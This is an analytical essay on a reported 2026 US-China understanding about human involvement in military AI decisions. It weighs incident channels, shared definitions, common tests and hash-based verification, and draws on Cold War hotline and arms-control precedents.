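The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Asked about this, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry said that China respected the American wording, but kept using "artificial intelligence". The disagreement is harmless in itself, but it is a poor start for two governments that will have to agree on what counts as an incident.

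Neither description of the dialogue mentions armed forces, though China's account of the leaders' meeting included the general principle that "AI must be kept under human control". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the visit ended without a formal agreement on AI. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

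### The November understanding

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication to guard against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control", but he did not mention military decisions. On the same day, the two presidents and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The dialogue would be a natural place to discuss AI in nuclear command, but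 the full text of the promise, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI or set a date.

The claim of a military understanding comes from an interview that Bessent gave CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes three versions of it:

1. Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
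2. SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
3. "[N]o major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

No Chinese official is known to have confirmed any of these versions. When reporters asked Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about the meeting with Putin on 23 November, he twice referred them to information China had already released, according to the ministry's record, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 23, 2026*. Both governments' accounts include the 2024 commitment, but the report of a 2026 commitment comes from a single American official, who presented it as one of the trip's major achievements.

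Bessent probably did not invent his account. Beijing has called for human control of military AI for years, so Xi would have had little reason to refuse. Nobody outside the meeting can tell whether Xi agreed to a rule about military operations or repeated the general principle, which Bessent then made more specific.

It is also unclear whether the dialogue has met since September. The talks had not yet taken place on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government is known to have announced a separate session by 5 December. They may count the conversation in Shenzhen as the November exchange, since Bessent said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

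### What "a human being involved" would require

Bessent's three versions would permit different things. American warships carry the Phalanx, a gun that can detect and fire at an incoming missile without further orders once the crew has switched it to automatic. The Phalanx is much older than any language model, but a navy that gave a similar job to a newer AI would break the first version unless switching it to automatic counts as human involvement. The other two versions would probably allow it, because one gun firing at one missile is not a major operation.

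A cyber model raises the opposite problem. If an officer starts an attack and the model then chooses all 32 steps, the operation satisfies the third version because a human launched it. But the model may end up in a hospital's network that the officer had never heard of.

"Involved" is just as vague. An officer could be involved with a targeting assistant by writing its rules a month in advance, watching it and being ready to turn it off, approving each target, or studying the evidence for each target before approving it. An officer who has to approve 300 suggestions in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each if they take no breaks.

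The understanding would also do nothing about a misleading summary. If a commander sent missile units out of their bases because a model put the wrong line first, a human would still have been involved in the decision.

### Why the rival could not see it

A strike that an officer considered for an hour looks the same from outside as one that software ordered. Only the most extreme violation would be visible, such as a battery returning fire within a tenth of a second, too fast for a human to have made that particular decision. A ten-minute delay would not show that a human decided, because a programmer can tell software to wait.

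Logs would be better evidence, but they bring back the trade-off between evidence and secrecy, because a log that shows who approved which target and when also reveals the targets. The army could black out everything except the times, but the rival would then see only times that the army could have made up. Even an accurate log shows only when an officer pressed a button, not whether the officer had read anything first.

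In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Perhaps it needs no enforcement, because leaders don't want software to start a war without them. A public rule could still help inside each army by giving officers grounds to refuse to connect a model directly to a weapon, and by making a leak about a violation more embarrassing. But the rival would learn almost nothing about what the army actually does.

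### Six ways to reduce the uncertainty

Other proposals would require less of each side than inspection. They differ in what each side would have to reveal and in which of the four layers (base model, adaptation, integration and reliance) the rival would learn about.

| Measure | What each side would disclose | Main cost or risk | Layers it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | That one of its models was involved in a particular accident | Embarrassment, and hints about where it uses AI agents | Integration, after something has gone wrong |
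| Statements of doctrine | Its rules for using models | The rules may be false, or officers may ignore them | Reliance, on paper |
| Shared definitions | Almost nothing | Time | None directly |
| Common tests | Test methods, or scores as well | A state can enter a weaker model than the one it uses | Base model, and adaptation if the military version takes part |
| Technical verification | Proof that a file has not changed | Years of development, and access for inspectors | Base model and adaptation |
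| Unofficial talks | Whatever the participants choose to mention | Participants may not know the answer or may not be free to give it | All four, in general terms |

**Incident notification** is the only one of these measures that the two governments have promised. Bessent wants each side to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its models, but according to EconoTimes, public statements don't establish who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

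A call from the rival government could make an accident seem more likely than an attack. In a hypothetical case, an AI agent from one country breaks into a power company in the other, and the victim's government at first thinks an attack and an accident equally likely. It believes the rival would call after only 70% of accidents, because sometimes nobody would notice in time, and would call and lie after 20% of deliberate attacks. A call then lowers the estimated chance of an attack from 50% to 22%, or 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.7). If no call comes, the estimate rises to 73%, or 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3).

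The channel could make some accidents more dangerous. Once both sides expect a call, silence that previously meant nothing will make a government look guilty, even if it has not yet noticed what its own agent did. If the rival would call and falsely claim an accident after 70% of its attacks, a call would not help distinguish accidents from attacks.

**Shared definitions** would have to come before most of the other measures. If the criminal who reportedly used a DeepSeek model against South Korean banks attacked an American bank next, Washington might call it an incident involving a Chinese model and expect a warning. DeepSeek would not know about the attack, because the criminal would be running a downloaded copy, so Beijing could reasonably reply that it had nothing to report. Bessent complained in his CNBC interview about "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use, so this disagreement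 may come soon. Officials could agree on whether such cases count, and on what "major" and "autonomous" mean, without revealing anything about their own forces.

**Statements of doctrine** already exist in a general form. China warned in its 2021 position paper on military AI that the technology could deepen "strategic miscalculation", and the Pentagon has a directive on autonomous weapons. More specific statements would be more useful in a crisis. Each side could state, for example, whether a commander who receives a model's summary of a foreign announcement also gets the original text. Knowing this would help the other side word its signals, and it is hard to see how an enemy could exploit the information, although either side could easily lie about it.

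One way to create **common tests** is for the governments to exchange methods, as Bessent suggested. For example, they could share the nuclear benchmark's method of asking a model the same question five times. Each army could then test its own military version in private and fix any problems it found. That would make accidents less likely without disclosing any scores, but neither side would learn more about the other.

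Exchanging scores would reveal more, but the United States would give up more than it got, because American testers can already measure most Chinese models themselves. Either military could also enter a weak model to seem harmless or a specially trained one to seem strong.

**Technical verification** tries to prove something about a model without showing it. The simplest tool is a hash, a short number that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one parameter changes the hash, and nobody can work out the parameters from it. The procedure might look like this:

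1. China gives the United States the hash of a model that it has promised not to alter.
2. Six months later, an American inspector visits a Chinese site and watches a computer calculate the hash again.
3. If the two numbers match, the file is the same.

The inspector leaves without the model, but a matching hash doesn't show that any headquarters uses this file, and a unit could run another model in the next room. Each legitimate update would need a new hash, so the rival would also learn how often the army changes its model. In more ambitious schemes, the chips themselves would keep a signed record of every model they run. Both armies would have to trust the chips, and neither is likely to trust hardware the other designed. None of these techniques could show how much an admiral relies on the output.

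**Unofficial talks** bring together scholars and retired officials, who can discuss awkward questions without committing their governments. The Brookings Institution in Washington and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run such a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and its participants have worked on a shared glossary. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported that experts at a Brookings discussion in October 2026 looked for practical steps for the official talks.

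A retired general could explain how staff officers generally treat a model's advice, which satellite images can't show. But the general's knowledge may be years out of date, and a Chinese participant who said too much could break China's secrecy laws. Former American officials told Chow that official AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for the United States to hold such talks, but it also gives Chinese participants good reason to say very little in them.

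### What the Cold War suggests

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) argues for judging the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce uncertainty between rivals without limiting their weapons. Lonergan notes that they are not arms control, because they include no enforcement or verification and would leave the balance of AI power unchanged. Lonergan thinks the Cold War offers some evidence about their prospects, though both the technology and the politics have changed.

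This seems the right standard, and it also shows the limits of what the two governments have agreed. Bessent described the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency", but an incident channel would reveal very little about either side's strength. It therefore can't correct the mistaken estimates of strength that may rule out a bargain, though it could help with accidents and misread signals. Because it discloses so little, it also avoids the danger that some models of technology races predict when rivals learn how close the race is.

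The best Cold War example in its favour is from June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War, the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Soviet ships nearby could have mistaken the flight for the start of an American intervention, so President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. The Soviet Union could see the flight anyway, so the message disclosed only its purpose.

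In 1972 the American and Soviet navies also agreed on rules to prevent dangerous manoeuvres at sea. The agreement needed no inspectors because captains could see whether the other side was following the rules. A rule requiring human approval of an AI's decisions could not be checked this way, because a captain who sees a destroyer turn away cannot see whether a human approved the turn.

### Would either side tell the truth?

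The Soviet Union sometimes used voluntary reporting to deceive. From 1987 the members of the treaty banning biological weapons exchanged information about their laboratories to build confidence, but the Soviet Union left a huge secret weapons programme out of its reports. Moscow admitted to the programme only in 1992. Nobody could inspect the laboratories without permission, and nobody can inspect military AI without permission either.

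After the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing for two days, until a Swedish power station detected the radiation. An AI accident inside a military network would give off nothing that a third country could measure. If it stayed inside the network, the government responsible would probably never report it. That government would be more likely to warn the other country if the accident had already spread there, because it would have less left to hide. Those accidents could also start a crisis, so a channel used only for them would still be worth having.

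### Would anyone answer?

China and the United States have had a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled several regular military talks. Six months later, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China refused. Chinese leaders evidently treat contact as something they can withdraw to show displeasure, so a line may be unavailable when both sides need it most.

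An AI channel might do slightly better, because a government whose own model has run out of control has a strong reason to use it. But if the channel stays with the Treasury and He Lifeng's trade officials, a warning about a PLA system would have to pass through several offices before anyone could send it. Kelly and colleagues want Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. One way would be to copy the operators of the Moscow hotline, who sent each other test messages every hour, often passages from literature. A daily test message between duty officers would expose no secrets and would let each government check whether the other was answering.
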